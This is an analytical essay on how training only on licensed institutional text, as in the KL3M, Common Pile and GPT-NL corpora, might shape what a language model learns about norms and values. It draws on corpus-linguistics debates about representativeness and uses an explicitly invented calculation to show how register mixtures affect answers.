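# What a language model trained only on licensed institutional text would learn about norms and values

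## Licensed institutional text and what a model can learn from it

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and most of its ability with words comes from the text its developers trained it on. Most developers take that text from the public web, in quantities too large for them to ask each writer for permission. A smaller group trains only on text it has clear legal permission to use, such as statutes, court opinions, patents, out-of-copyright books, research articles under open licences, and newspaper archives that publishers have agreed to supply. Institutions wrote, edited or published much of this material. A model trained on little else might learn a different picture of how people live, what they approve of and how they disagree than one also trained on web forums and blogs.

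### Training, and why permission matters

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers repeatedly adjust a model so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text called a corpus. Modern pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given, whether a court judgment or a quarrel. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Limits on licensed text matter most in pretraining, because that is where a model learns the structure of a language and most of its knowledge of the world.

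Developers who accept those limits give legal, ethical and practical reasons. In the United States, developers who copy without permission usually claim fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, consider it too uncertain to rely on, since judges and juries decide it on the facts of each case and the rules differ between countries. They also worry that a website's terms may forbid scraping or machine learning, and that the site's owner might be able to sue for breach of contract even where copyright law excuses the copying. Kandpal and colleagues add that few writers agreed to this use of their work, and that developers who train on unlicensed text cannot freely share their datasets with other researchers.

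The courts have not settled the matter. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a legal search tool, but the court specified that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a federal judge in Manhattan has yet to rule on fair use in the combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft.

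### Licensed, edited, institutionally published

Three properties of such text are easy to confuse. A text is licensed, in a loose sense that includes the public domain, if a developer may lawfully train on it because the owner gave permission or because no copyright exists. It is edited if someone other than the writer checked it, and could change it, before readers saw it. It is institutionally published if a court, agency, publisher, library or similar body released it.

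A US court opinion has all three. An answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, is openly licensed under the site's terms, but the writer may be anyone and no editor has to approve the answer before it appears (other users can correct it later). A newspaper article has been edited and a publisher takes responsibility for it, but it is usually under ordinary copyright and can't be used without a deal. A private letter from 1880 that a city archive has scanned and released is free to use and comes from an institution, though its writer never meant it for print. A Reddit thread typically has none of the three.

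The distinction matters because a model learns the same thing from a sentence whether or not it is licensed. Licensing can therefore affect what a model learns about norms only by determining whose writing it is trained on. Work by American federal agencies is generally free to use because the law denies it copyright. Scientists often license their papers openly because open-access mandates push them to, and large publishers can sell permission to use their text. People who complain about a landlord on a forum have probably never thought about licensing their posts.

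Editing, by contrast, changes the words themselves. Editors remove slang, hesitation and remarks that might embarrass somebody. Institutional publication affects whose words enter the record and on what occasions. So if a model trained on licensed text sounded like a civil servant, the licence might have little to do with it, and adding unedited licensed text might help. For example, Kandpal and colleagues include logs from the public chat channels of Ubuntu, a free operating system, which go back to 2004 and are in the public domain.

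The phrase "licensed institutional text" is best used only for material with all three properties. Real licensed corpora contain a good deal of this material, along with other text in amounts that depend on the rule their makers follow.

### Three grades of restriction

KL3M has the strictest rule. The corpus contains over 132 million documents from 16 sources and began as training data for a legal language model. Bommarito and colleagues put every candidate source through three tests, in order.

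1. Was the text free of copyright from the moment of its creation? Works of the US federal government are, by statute. So are statutes and judicial decisions, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court laid down in 1834 and revisited in 2020.
2. If not, has it entered the public domain since? Copyright may have expired, which is why KL3M has the 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary and no recent one. A special provision may apply, as with patents, or the owner may have given up all rights.
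3. If copyright still holds, does the licence grant rights with few enough strings attached? Here Bommarito and colleagues look at whether it allows commercial use and adapted versions, whether a developer could realistically credit the source, whether it forbids machine learning, and whether it has a share-alike clause.

Text that passes either of the first two tests needs no further check, on the reasoning that without a valid copyright most contractual restrictions have nothing to stand on. Few sources come in by the third. The European Union's Official Journal does, since a developer need only acknowledge a single body. (The treatment of British text is less tidy: Bommarito and colleagues fault the UK's Open Government Licence for restricting computational analysis, then admit UK legislation under that same licence.)

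Wikipedia fails the third test. Its licence has a share-alike clause, which requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. Bommarito and colleagues interpret this clause as applying to any model trained on the text. The licence also requires credit to the contributors. When the researchers asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a model developer could comply, it said that a general notice to customers would not be enough. They left Wikipedia out, but acknowledged that the Foundation's interpretation is not definitive.

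*GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by the European digital-policy group Open Future, says it is "almost certainly not true" that the share-alike clause applies to a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. That may well be right, but the duty to give credit would remain, and nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output back to the particular articles behind it.

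This caution makes the dataset less varied. Kandpal and colleagues observe that KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, and they attribute this to its ban on share-alike text. The ban can't be the whole explanation, because KL3M also excludes most text under the plain attribution licence, including a great many research papers. Crediting thousands of separate authors is impractical. But any novel whose copyright has run out would pass the second test. Bommarito and colleagues evaluated hundreds of sources and chose 16 to begin with, so the narrowness comes partly from the law and partly from that initial choice.

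The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus from 30 sources, sits in the middle. Kandpal and colleagues accept public-domain text and any licence that meets the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation under which anyone may access, use, change and share a work for any purpose. This rules out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation but allows share-alike licences, so the corpus includes Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped several popular collections whose labels they could not trust, because of concerns about "license laundering", where somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant.

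The remaining approach is to contract with the owners. The main example is GPT-NL, a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO and two public partners, which is in closed testing. In July 2025 TNO announced an agreement with the trade association of Dutch news publishers, covering the archives of more than 30 national and regional titles (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). According to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), the news publishers and other partners supplied about 25 billion Dutch tokens, and the part of the corpus that anyone can download contains some 36 billion more. The partners' share is therefore roughly two-fifths of the Dutch text.

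Open Future reports that the publishers got nothing up front and that contributors together are to share half of the net licence revenue once the model earns any. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains that the team did not want to treat its partners as one-off sellers, and offered them seats on a board with a say in the project. If a publisher pulls out, its articles can't be removed from a finished model, so the team either takes steps to keep that content out of the model's answers or keeps paying until it releases a new version.

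These three corpora can't be ranked from strictest to loosest. GPT-NL includes copyrighted newspapers, which the Common Pile would exclude, but it excludes share-alike text, which the Common Pile includes.

| Kind of text | KL3M | Common Pile | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling in the public domain | admits | admits | admits |
| Wikipedia article | refuses | admits | refuses |
| Stack Exchange answer | refuses | admits | refuses |
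| Current newspaper article under ordinary copyright | refuses | refuses | admits, by contract |
| Reddit thread | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Contracts also favour institutions in a way that open licences don't. Open Future points out that only large, organised owners can realistically negotiate one, which excludes individual writers. With money and goodwill, a developer can therefore add a whole national press to a corpus and still add very little of what its readers say to each other.

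EU law lets developers mine text that is lawfully accessible online unless the owner has opted out, but GPT-NL's developers, as Open Future stresses, exclude much that they could lawfully use. Van Oort and colleagues give a legal reason, which is that no available crawler reliably recognises every form an opt-out can take. Their other reason is unrelated to copyright and reflects a judgement about values that the developers made before training began. They say that text from Reddit, and from web crawls in general, may be full of "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions".

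### Four meanings of learning norms and values

Teaching a model human norms could mean at least four things, and whether licensed institutional text does so depends on the meaning. A pedestrian at a red light on an empty street late at night can illustrate the differences.

A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, which in this case means roughly how many would cross on red. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of. It can conflict with the descriptive norm or depend on details that a count of crossings would miss. For example, nobody might mind an adult crossing alone, but people might disapprove if the same adult crossed beside a child who was waiting for green. The traffic code is separate from both norms and may forbid crossing on red at any hour. Institutional text contains many written rules, and a model could easily mistake the rule for the norm.

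Opinions about the empty street may also differ between groups, such as parents of small children, taxi drivers, teenagers and police officers, and within each group. A model that has learned only that "people think it's fine" misses this variation, even if the summary is correct on average. To capture it, the model must be able to estimate what share of each group holds each view.

The fourth meaning concerns the model's own conduct. If someone at a red light with no car in sight asks whether to cross, the model may tell them to wait, tell them to look both ways and cross, or recite the law. An observer at the crossing or a decent survey could show that the model's knowledge of the other three kinds is wrong. Neither could show that its disposition to answer a certain way is wrong, only whether it agrees with what some group does or approves of. The model's advice can easily differ from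 its knowledge. It might estimate that most people cross and still advise everyone to wait, or tell everyone to cross while failing to predict that many parents would object.

Even the disposition is hard to pin down in a base model, because it varies with the prompt. If the prompt looks like a road-safety leaflet, the model will probably continue with advice to wait, but if it looks like a novel, the character may well cross without waiting. The corpus determines which voices the model can continue and how readily it adopts each. Post-training then makes one of them, more or less, the assistant's.

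Licensed institutional text would give a model plenty of material about crossing on red, including the traffic code, judgments about pedestrians hit by cars, and perhaps an agency's count of how many people do it. Through such counts, institutions record what people do, sometimes more accurately than people report it themselves. But the text would probably contain few offhand remarks like "of course I crossed, it was midnight", which show that a practice is so ordinary that nobody thinks to defend it.

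No direct test of this expectation has turned up. Such a test would involve training two models of the same size in the same way, one on licensed institutional text and the other on web text, and then questioning both about all four kinds of learning. Kandpal and colleagues came fairly close when they compared their corpus with other openly licensed ones in a controlled setting, but they were interested in how capable the resulting models were.

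The existing evidence is indirect. Research on the text includes corpus linguists' theories of what a collection of texts can represent, audits of what the licensed corpora contain, and work by historians and social scientists on whom institutions record and how. Research on models includes training runs that vary only the data, which are the best guide to cause and effect but seldom measure values. Other studies do measure values, but in models that differ in much else besides their data. The few released models trained on licensed text also differ from other models in these ways. Open Future says its own comparison between GPT-NL and Apertus, a Swiss model that does use the open web, cannot show cause because the two models differ in too many ways. Research on post-training bears on whether a difference created in pretraining would still be visible in the assistant people use.

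## What corpus linguistics says about representative text

Corpus linguists study a language by collecting texts and counting what is in them. Since the 1960s they have argued about representativeness, which is how far a collection supports conclusions about the language it was drawn from. They mostly wanted better grammars and dictionaries and weren't thinking about values. But like model developers, they can't collect everything people say and write, and the easiest texts to collect come from publishers and libraries.

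### Two classic corpora

The Brown Corpus was designed to represent English text published in the United States in 1961. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a Lancaster University teaching unit, explains that the samples came from the holdings of two libraries in Providence. A text was therefore eligible only if a publisher had accepted it and a library had acquired it. The corpus contains no conversation. It has about a million words, in 500 samples of 2,000 words each. A panel of experts divided the samples among 15 categories, with 80 samples of scientific and scholarly writing, 44 of news reporting, 30 of government documents and the like, and nine of humour.

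The makers of the British National Corpus (BNC), which dates from the early 1990s, tried to do better on both counts. The corpus has about 100 million words, 10% of them transcribed speech. For the written part, they considered what people read as well as what people write. To choose which popular novels to include, for example, they consulted best-seller lists and library lending figures. Books and periodicals still supply about 90% of the written part, and unpublished writing only 4%.

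For the spoken part, 124 volunteers of different ages and social classes recorded their own conversations for up to a week. They produced roughly four million words, according to Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, a critical review of the field. The rest of the speech comes from meetings, lectures, broadcasts and similar occasions. Everyday conversation therefore makes up about 4% of the corpus, even though its makers made an unusual effort to collect it.

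That is very little, whether measured by the language people produce or the language they receive. Another Lancaster unit, *Corpus representativeness and balance*, reprints part of a 1992 article in which Atkins, Clear and Ostler make this distinction. Conversation has many producers with a few listeners each, while a tabloid has a few producers and a huge readership. Atkins, Clear and Ostler think private conversation deserves a significant place by both measures, and point out that most people rarely write anything long.

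Licensed institutional text also does badly by this standard. Newspapers and popular novels are widely read, but patents, court opinions and agency notices have few writers and, mostly, few readers. A corpus full of them needs a justification other than how many people write or read such text.

### Biber's case against proportional sampling

In *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993), the linguist Douglas Biber defines a sample as representative to the extent that it captures all the variety in the population. That variety covers the range of text types in a language and the range of linguistic patterns within and across them. The text types come first, because a corpus that lacks a type of text will also lack any linguistic patterns found only in that type.

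On this view, the size of a corpus matters less than the order in which its compilers make their decisions. They should first define the target population by deciding which texts belong to it and what categories it contains. Then they need a sampling frame, an itemised list from which to draw texts. Biber warns that if they skip the first step, nobody can judge whether the corpus is representative, because the population it should represent is undefined.

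Compilers who have a list of the texts could give each one an equal chance of selection, but the sample might then miss rare kinds of text by chance. Biber prefers stratified sampling, in which compilers divide the population into categories and draw at random within each, so every category is sure to appear. The method works well because texts from different categories usually differ more than texts from the same category.

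This leaves open how large each category should be. In a proportional sample, each category has the same share as it has in the population. Biber rejects that design for three reasons, in passages that Váradi quotes at length.

1. Nobody knows the proportions. The only way to get them right would be to recruit a cross-section of people and collect all the language they use.
2. The result would be dull. Biber puts conversations at 90% of the texts in a language, and argues that linguists don't need a corpus to find out that conversations resemble each other. The other 10% contains most of the kinds of language they want to study.
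3. Frequency isn't importance. Books, newspapers and news broadcasts have more influence than their numbers suggest, and some rare kinds of text matter a great deal in "defining a culture".

The 90% figure is a guess, as it must be if nobody knows the proportions, and it is a share of texts, not words. But the true share of conversation is unlikely to be anywhere near the BNC's 4%.

The third reason is probably the best defence of institutional text. Hardly anyone reads a tenancy statute, but it binds every tenant. A model that had never seen one would miss something important about how the society works, even if it accurately reproduced how tenants talk.

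Still, Biber was designing corpora to describe how English works in each register, a kind of language tied to a situation, such as conversation or legal writing. Someone who wants to know how many people approve of a practice needs the kind of overall figure that Biber considered uninteresting. A corpus with 100 texts from each of 50 registers might be unsuitable for estimating that figure even if it serves a grammarian very well.

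Licensed corpora also reverse Biber's order of work. Their makers start with a legal rule, use it to list the permitted texts, and accept whatever population those texts cover. The three tests that Bommarito and colleagues apply to KL3M clearly determine which texts belong in the corpus, but they were not designed to capture how any particular community speaks or thinks.

### Váradi, Leech and the appeal of sheer size

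Váradi's main complaint is that Biber changed the meaning of "representative". Statisticians and the general public expect a representative sample to have the same proportions as the population, but Biber dropped that requirement. Váradi also thinks it unfair to criticise proportional sampling for ignoring importance, since it isn't meant to account for it. And because nobody has proposed a way to measure importance, compilers end up using their own opinions to decide what counts as evidence about the language.

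He is right about importance, I think any developer would have to concede, but his own standard is close to unusable.

For the nine humour samples in the Brown Corpus to be proportional, humour would have to make up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote in the year the corpus covers. Checking this would require a proportional sample, which is what the corpus designer is trying to create. Váradi avoids this circularity by sampling people instead of texts, because a census gives their ages, sexes and other characteristics. The BNC's compilers deliberately used this method only for conversation, since a week of recording by 124 volunteers would capture few lectures or legal proceedings.

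Geoffrey Leech, another prominent corpus linguist, was more resigned. Corpas Pastor and Seghiri cite his 1991 remark that the assumption of representativeness "must be regarded largely as an act of faith". In a later interview, *Principles and applications of Corpus Linguistics*, Leech argued for the word "representativity" because it allows corpora to be more or less representative. That is a helpful way to think about training text. No licensed or web corpus fully represents English, but one can be less representative than another in a particular respect.

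John Sinclair favoured very large corpora that keep growing, and hoped their size would make them balanced. According to Váradi, linguists still tell of an Oxford debate in which Leech helped argue for balanced corpora and the audience sided with Sinclair's team. Developers who train on the web have, in effect, sided with Sinclair too. But *Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls the assumption that a big enough corpus balances itself "arguably unwarranted". More text from people who like to post online still leaves out those who don't. So a web-scale corpus is a useful comparison for a licensed one, but not a standard of correctness.

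### The quarrel over COCA

Almost thirty years after his article, Biber returned to the problem with two colleagues and found little agreement on what "representative" meant. *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022) lists ten meanings in use, including a miniature of the population, coverage of its variety, "good enough for a particular purpose", and the view that a representative corpus is impossible.

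*Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* defines representativeness, in its opening chapter, as the extent to which a corpus permits accurate generalisations about the linguistic patterns typical of a domain (an area of language use). Compilers have to check that the corpus covers the kinds of text in the domain and shows how the linguistic feature they are studying is distributed there. Both checks depend on the research goal, so a corpus can be representative for one purpose but not for another.

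A corpus could have good official counts of how many pedestrians cross on red and still be a poor guide to norms, such as what parents or taxi drivers think of people who do it.

Egbert and colleagues complain that nearly all of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a widely used collection of about a billion words, is "either edited writing or scripted speech produced by professionals" (quoted in Davies 2023, a review of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*). They point out that most Americans never write or speak professionally, and they list emails, text messages, workplace talk and unscripted conversation as missing. Apart from copyright, their description of COCA comes close to fitting licensed institutional text.

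Mark Davies, who built COCA, answered that he never claimed it represented all of American English, only that it was balanced across genres. He also noted that it contains some 127 million words of unscripted conversation from national television and radio. The BNC, which its admirers judge less harshly, had no web text until a 2021 update, while COCA has over 250 million words of it. Findings from COCA also agree with those from other corpora and with surveys of native speakers, and Davies considers this agreement better validation than any statement in a corpus's documentation.

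Agreement between corpora is good evidence about grammar and vocabulary, which is what those studies mostly examined. It is weaker evidence about attitudes, since several corpora can agree because they all lack the same people. The broadcast talk is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Guests on a national programme may have no script, but a producer chose them and they know that strangers are listening. Their grammar is probably close to that of ordinary conversation, but they may be less candid than they would be in private about, say, paying a builder in cash.

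### Reading a culture off its libraries

Some researchers have used Google Books to study values as well as language. They used its public counts of how often words and short phrases appear each year to trace changes in individualism, gender and urban life. The second version of the dataset, from 2012, covers eight million books, and most of the scanned books came from university libraries. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) argue that most conclusions of this sort are doubtful.

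One reason is that the dataset includes each book only once, however many people read it, so prolific authors have a large influence. Between 1940 and 1953, the novelist Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character named Lanny Budd. In the English fiction data, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

The other problem is that the mix of books changed. Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies between pairs of decades. They averaged the two decades' frequencies, measured how far each decade departed from that average, and calculated how much each word or symbol contributed to the total. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributions in the general English data came from opening and closing parentheses. Words such as "percent", "data" and "model" also rose. In the 1960s "Figure" with a capital letter overtook "figure", presumably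 because of captions and references to them. This happened because the libraries had acquired more scientific writing, not because English speakers had changed how they talked about figures.

This undermines at least one claim about culture. Earlier researchers had noticed that mentions of any given year fade faster than they used to, and inferred that society forgets its past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues found that mentions of years reach increasingly high peaks in the general data but not in the better-filtered fiction data, probably because scientists cite recent papers by year. Even the first version of the fiction data contained so much medical writing that "patients" was among the words whose use rose most.

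The counts do reflect big events, such as the rise of "Hitler" and "war" in the 1940s. But a trend in the totals may come from a change in what libraries hold rather than in how people used words, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

Training corpora have weaknesses similar to those of Google Books. Developers usually remove duplicate documents, so a novel that millions have read may count once, the same as a patent nobody has read. An agency that issues thousands of similar notices can skew word frequencies, as the prolific Upton Sinclair did in Google Books. But Google Books gave users only strings of up to five words, without the documents they came from. A language model is trained on long passages, and can learn that "Figure" is used one way in a journal and "figure" another way in a novel. The critique of Google Books therefore applies fully to a model's overall averages,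 but less to what the model learns about each kind of text.

### Language models as models of varieties

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, bring this tradition to language models. They claim that a language model is always a model of some variety of language, namely the one its training corpus represents, whether or not the developers know which variety that is. A variety, for them, is a population of texts that one can pick out by three things:

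- dialect, the social background of the people who produce the texts;
- register, the situation in which they produce them;
- period, the time when they do so.

Language varieties nest and overlap. English is a variety, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. Any collection of texts represents at least the smallest variety that contains them all, though it may do so badly. For example, a few emails and transcripts from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well".

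This definition lets us describe licensed institutional text fairly exactly. Its dialect is mostly the standard written language of educated professionals, and its registers are rulings, regulations, reports, research articles and reference works. It mixes periods, because government documents and open-access science are often recent while the novels are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. Much of the informal dialogue in such a mixture might therefore come from fiction written a century ago, in which case a model trained on it would also learn some of its ideas about courtship or servants from that fiction.

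As a claim about linguistic form, the account is hard to dispute, partly because it is nearly true by definition. If every corpus represents some variety of language, every model must be a model of some variety. The account makes a real prediction when it implies that models will handle varieties they have seen better than ones they haven't, and one research group has trained otherwise identical models on different registers. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American English, which would be more likely to misread the British "boot" of a car.

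They also argue that a society's values are present in its patterns of language use, so a corpus that balances dialects and registers will produce a model whose values are closer to society's. They use the term "varietal misalignment" for a mismatch between the variety of language that developers want and the one the developers' corpus represents, and consider it a major source of misaligned behaviour. They suggest that models stereotype certain groups partly because the training text contains too little of those groups' writing about themselves.

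That last suggestion is plausible, and it counts against institutional text, in which officials and researchers often describe people who don't get to reply. But the general inference from language to values is much weaker than the claim about form. The article is theoretical and illustrates its point about bias with two hypothetical models. People who share a dialect can disagree about almost anything, and the same person may express different values in different registers. A judge, for example, can enforce a rule in a written opinion and call it silly at dinner. Collecting opinions from judges of every region and class would balance the dialects but still leave out what those judges say in casual conversation.

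Grieve and colleagues also recognise that a perfectly balanced corpus of English would contain racist text, because some English text is racist, and that a model trained on it could produce more. A corpus can match a society's language without matching its moral aspirations. They propose giving extra weight to varieties whose outlook society wants to encourage. This brings back Biber's notion of importance, along with Váradi's objection that somebody has to decide what is important. The GPT-NL team made such a decision when it excluded Reddit partly for the opinions found there, a choice that may have been sensible but can't be justified by representativeness.

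### How the mixture affects an answer

A small calculation shows what the balance of registers can and can't do. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that people mention some practice, such as paying a builder in cash, in two registers. In conversation, 70% of mentions approve of it. In official text, 20% do. If conversation supplies a share *c* of all the mentions in a corpus, the overall approval rate is

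0.7 × *c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*).

This comes to 35% if conversation makes up 30% of the corpus, 21% if it makes up 2%, and 65% if it makes up the 90% that Biber guessed. People's opinions are the same in all three corpora, and only the mixture of text differs.

The approval rate a corpus shows depends on conversation's share of the mentions of the practice, which may be smaller than its share of the text. If official documents mentioned the practice five times as often per page as conversation did, a corpus with 30% conversation would show about 24% approval.

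However, a model won't necessarily approve at the overall rate, because it predicts each token from the context and can learn that conversational passages tend to express approval and official ones tend not to. If it learned the two registers separately and perfectly, it would approve 70% of the time when given a conversational prompt, whichever of these corpora it was trained on. The mix of registers in the corpus would then matter only when the prompt left the register unclear, as a plain question like "Is it all right to pay in cash?" may well do.

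That separation is harder when conversation is scarce. Out of 1,000 mentions, the corpus with 30% conversation has 300 conversational ones and the corpus with 2% has 20. Even if a statistician looked only at the conversational mentions, an estimate from 20 would typically be off by about ten percentage points, compared with less than three for 300.

A model is also likely to fill gaps with what it has learned elsewhere. As a crude illustration, suppose it treats the overall approval rate as if it were worth 50 extra conversational mentions. (Real models follow no such fixed rule.)

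| | 30% conversation | 2% conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval across all mentions | 35% | 21% |
| Conversational mentions in 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Answer to a conversational prompt, registers learned separately | 70% | 70% |
| Answer if the model also leans on the overall rate | 65% | 35% |

In the last row, the second model might sound conversational but give an answer much closer to the official view, because casual style is everywhere in conversation while opinions about any one practice are rare. Similarly, Biber noticed that short samples are enough to study common grammatical features, but rare ones need much more text.

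The number of relevant examples therefore matters as well as their share. Two per cent of a trillion-token corpus would be 20 billion tokens, which is thousands of times as much as the BNC volunteers recorded and probably plenty for learning how people chat. Whether it would be enough for learning what they think depends on who is talking and what about. The Ubuntu chat logs in the Common Pile are real conversation, but mainly about getting an operating system to work, so a model could train on all of them and learn little about paying builders.

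## What licensed corpora contain and what curation removes

The Ubuntu chat logs are one of 30 sources in the Common Pile, and anyone who downloads the corpus can count how much of it they make up. An audit counts text in this way but doesn't compare models trained on it. It can show that everyday talk is scarce, or that a filter discards one group's writing more often than another's. Counting alone can't show whether a model trained on the remaining text would keep the registers apart or fill gaps in one with what it learned from another.

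### The text behind the Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, both called Comma, on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile. They trained the first on about a trillion tokens and published each source's share. The table below groups the sources by kind and shows how reweighting changed their shares. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

| Kind of text | Share after filtering | Share of training mixture |
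|---|---|---|
| Research papers and abstracts | 19% | 34% |
| Technical discussion (Stack Exchange, GitHub, Ubuntu chat) | 7% | 20% |
| Program code | 14% | 13% |
| Wikis | 4% | 10% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Government, legal and patent text | 43% | 8.5% |
| Textbooks and recent open-access books | 1% | 2.4% |
| Out-of-copyright books | 7% | 2.1% |
| Datasets of example tasks | 0.2% | 0.5% |
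| Transcribed YouTube speech | 1% | 0.47% |
| News | under 0.02% | 0.038% |

Only part of the mixture is licensed institutional text in the strict sense. Papers, official documents, books and news make up a little under half of it, and some of the papers are preprints that no editor has checked. Code and technical discussion are another third. Comma is therefore an imperfect test of what a model learns from institutional text, though it may be a good guide to what developers who accept open licences will do in practice.

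Medicine dominates the research papers. The largest collection of them, peS2o, supplies 27% of the mixture. About 39% of its papers are labelled "medicine", compared with 2% for sociology and under 0.5% for philosophy (a paper can have several labels). If medical papers are about as long as the others, they make up roughly a tenth of Comma's training text, more than the government, legal and patent text combined. A model could learn a lot from these papers about how many people drink, smoke or sleep badly, but mostly from authors who treat these habits as risk factors.

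People do argue in this corpus. Each Stack Exchange document contains a question with its comments and answers, and the accepted answer comes first, followed by the others in order of votes. The GitHub threads are discussions of faults and proposed changes in software. Kandpal and colleagues also included Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. A model could learn from all this how strangers correct each other and what sort of answer wins approval. But most of the arguments are about software or encyclopaedia articles. (Stack Exchange also has sites on subjects such as parenting, whose share Kandpal and colleagues don't report.)

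There is much less speech. Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material under an open licence, then used speech recognition to transcribe 1.1 million videos. The transcripts contain about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much as volunteers recorded for the British National Corpus. They include lectures, tutorials, reviews, speeches and vlogs, which means much of the speech is one person talking to an audience. Kandpal and colleagues used the transcripts only once in the mixture but repeated many other sources six times.

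The news comes from 20 outlets that publish under open licences. They include Global Voices, the Russian exile site Meduza, the Vatican's Agenzia Fides and the Iranian agency Tasnim, but no large commercial daily. This is an odd sample of the world's journalism, but it makes up only 0.038% of the mixture, so it probably has little influence.

A corpus may include only the official text from a source that also carries public comments. Regulations.gov, a US government website, publishes proposed rules and comments from the public, but Kandpal and colleagues say they took the documents that federal agencies published there. A model trained on those documents could learn what an agency proposed, but would miss most of the public's comments, except where the agency summarised them.

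### Weights chosen by test scores

Kandpal and colleagues chose this mixture; the law didn't determine it. By size, code made up 63% of the raw collection and patents 13%. They discarded about 95% of the code, mostly because they wanted only well-documented programs in common programming languages, which raised patents to 36% of the filtered text. If they had trained on all the filtered text in proportion to its size, government, legal and patent text would have made up 43% of the total.

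The researchers trained a small model on 28 billion tokens from each source that was large enough, then gave each model seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They set the weights by hand, raising them for sources whose models did well and lowering them for sources whose models did badly. They repeated peS2o six times and used only a quarter of the patent text, which reduced its share to 4.1%. They assumed that the small sources were good and repeated those six times too.

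One of the seven tests asks about social situations, so the procedure took some account of social knowledge. But it favoured text that helps a model pass tests, rather than the variety Biber wanted in a corpus or the proportions Váradi wanted. Another developer could start from the same licences, choose different weights, and train a model mostly on patents and court opinions.

For roughly the last 38 billion tokens of training, Kandpal and colleagues used only sources they considered high quality. They left out all the government, legal and patent text, the out-of-copyright books, the GitHub and Ubuntu discussions and the YouTube transcripts. The largest remaining sources were code, open-access books, wikis and Stack Exchange. Developers often save their best text for the end because they expect it to have more effect there, so official prose may have influenced Comma less than even its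 8.5% share suggests.

### KL3M and the language of company filings

KL3M is much closer to pure institutional text. Bommarito and colleagues count 16 sources but list only 15. These include court opinions and dockets, federal regulations, government websites, patents, British legislation, the European Union's Official Journal and EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings.

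EDGAR supplies about 975 billion of an estimated 1,348 billion tokens, or 72%. Court records supply 7%, and patents and GovInfo, a database of federal publications, supply about 6% each. The US Code, which contains the general and permanent federal statutes, has 70 million tokens, about one in 19,000.

Companies wrote most of KL3M's text, because the law requires them to tell investors about their business, although Kandpal and colleagues describe the corpus as almost entirely government documents. This text is also an exception to the description of the corpus as free of copyright. EDGAR filings pass only the third of KL3M's legal tests, based on the argument that securities law and the database's terms give the public sufficient rights to use them.

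A typical annual report describes the company's business, lists the risks it faces and discusses its results. Lawyers check the wording because a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit. A model trained on thousands of these reports could learn what companies consider prudent to disclose. It would learn much less about what employees say to each other after a bad quarter, and would learn that mainly from the records of disputes that went to court.

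The collection is less dull than one would expect from its totals. Bommarito and colleagues highlight a 1951 handbook for loggers and the US Department of Agriculture's advice on preparing turducken, a chicken inside a duck inside a turkey. Both documents give practical instructions, and the second concerns a family dinner. But an official wrote it to prevent food poisoning, and a model would need other text to learn whether guests find the dish festive or ridiculous.

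These are shares of a collection, and Bommarito and colleagues estimated the token counts from a snapshot of part of the data. A developer could reweight the collection, as Kandpal and colleagues did theirs, but reweighting cannot add a kind of text that is missing from all the sources.

### Copyright and old prejudices

Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that copyright encourages developers to train on whatever text is easy to get and legally safe, even when it is demonstrably biased. The paper discusses two legally safe sources, public-domain works and works under Creative Commons licences. The obvious worry with public-domain books is their age. When Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, American books were reliably out of copyright only if they had been published before 1929, so most free novels reflect the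 attitudes of the 1920s or earlier.

Choosing data for legal safety can also produce stranger samples. *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (Authors Alliance, 2018) highlights one of Levendowski's examples, the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Investigators published the emails, which became a popular dataset because researchers had little other workplace email. The emails are unusually candid, but they come from a company with an unethical culture, and researchers have used them to study gender bias and power dynamics.

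Levendowski's remedy is to train on copyrighted works as well, arguing that fair use permits it. The research company Fast Forward Labs, in *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), found the legal analysis persuasive but thought the benefits overstated. It saw no reason to think recent textbooks would be less biased than Wikipedia.

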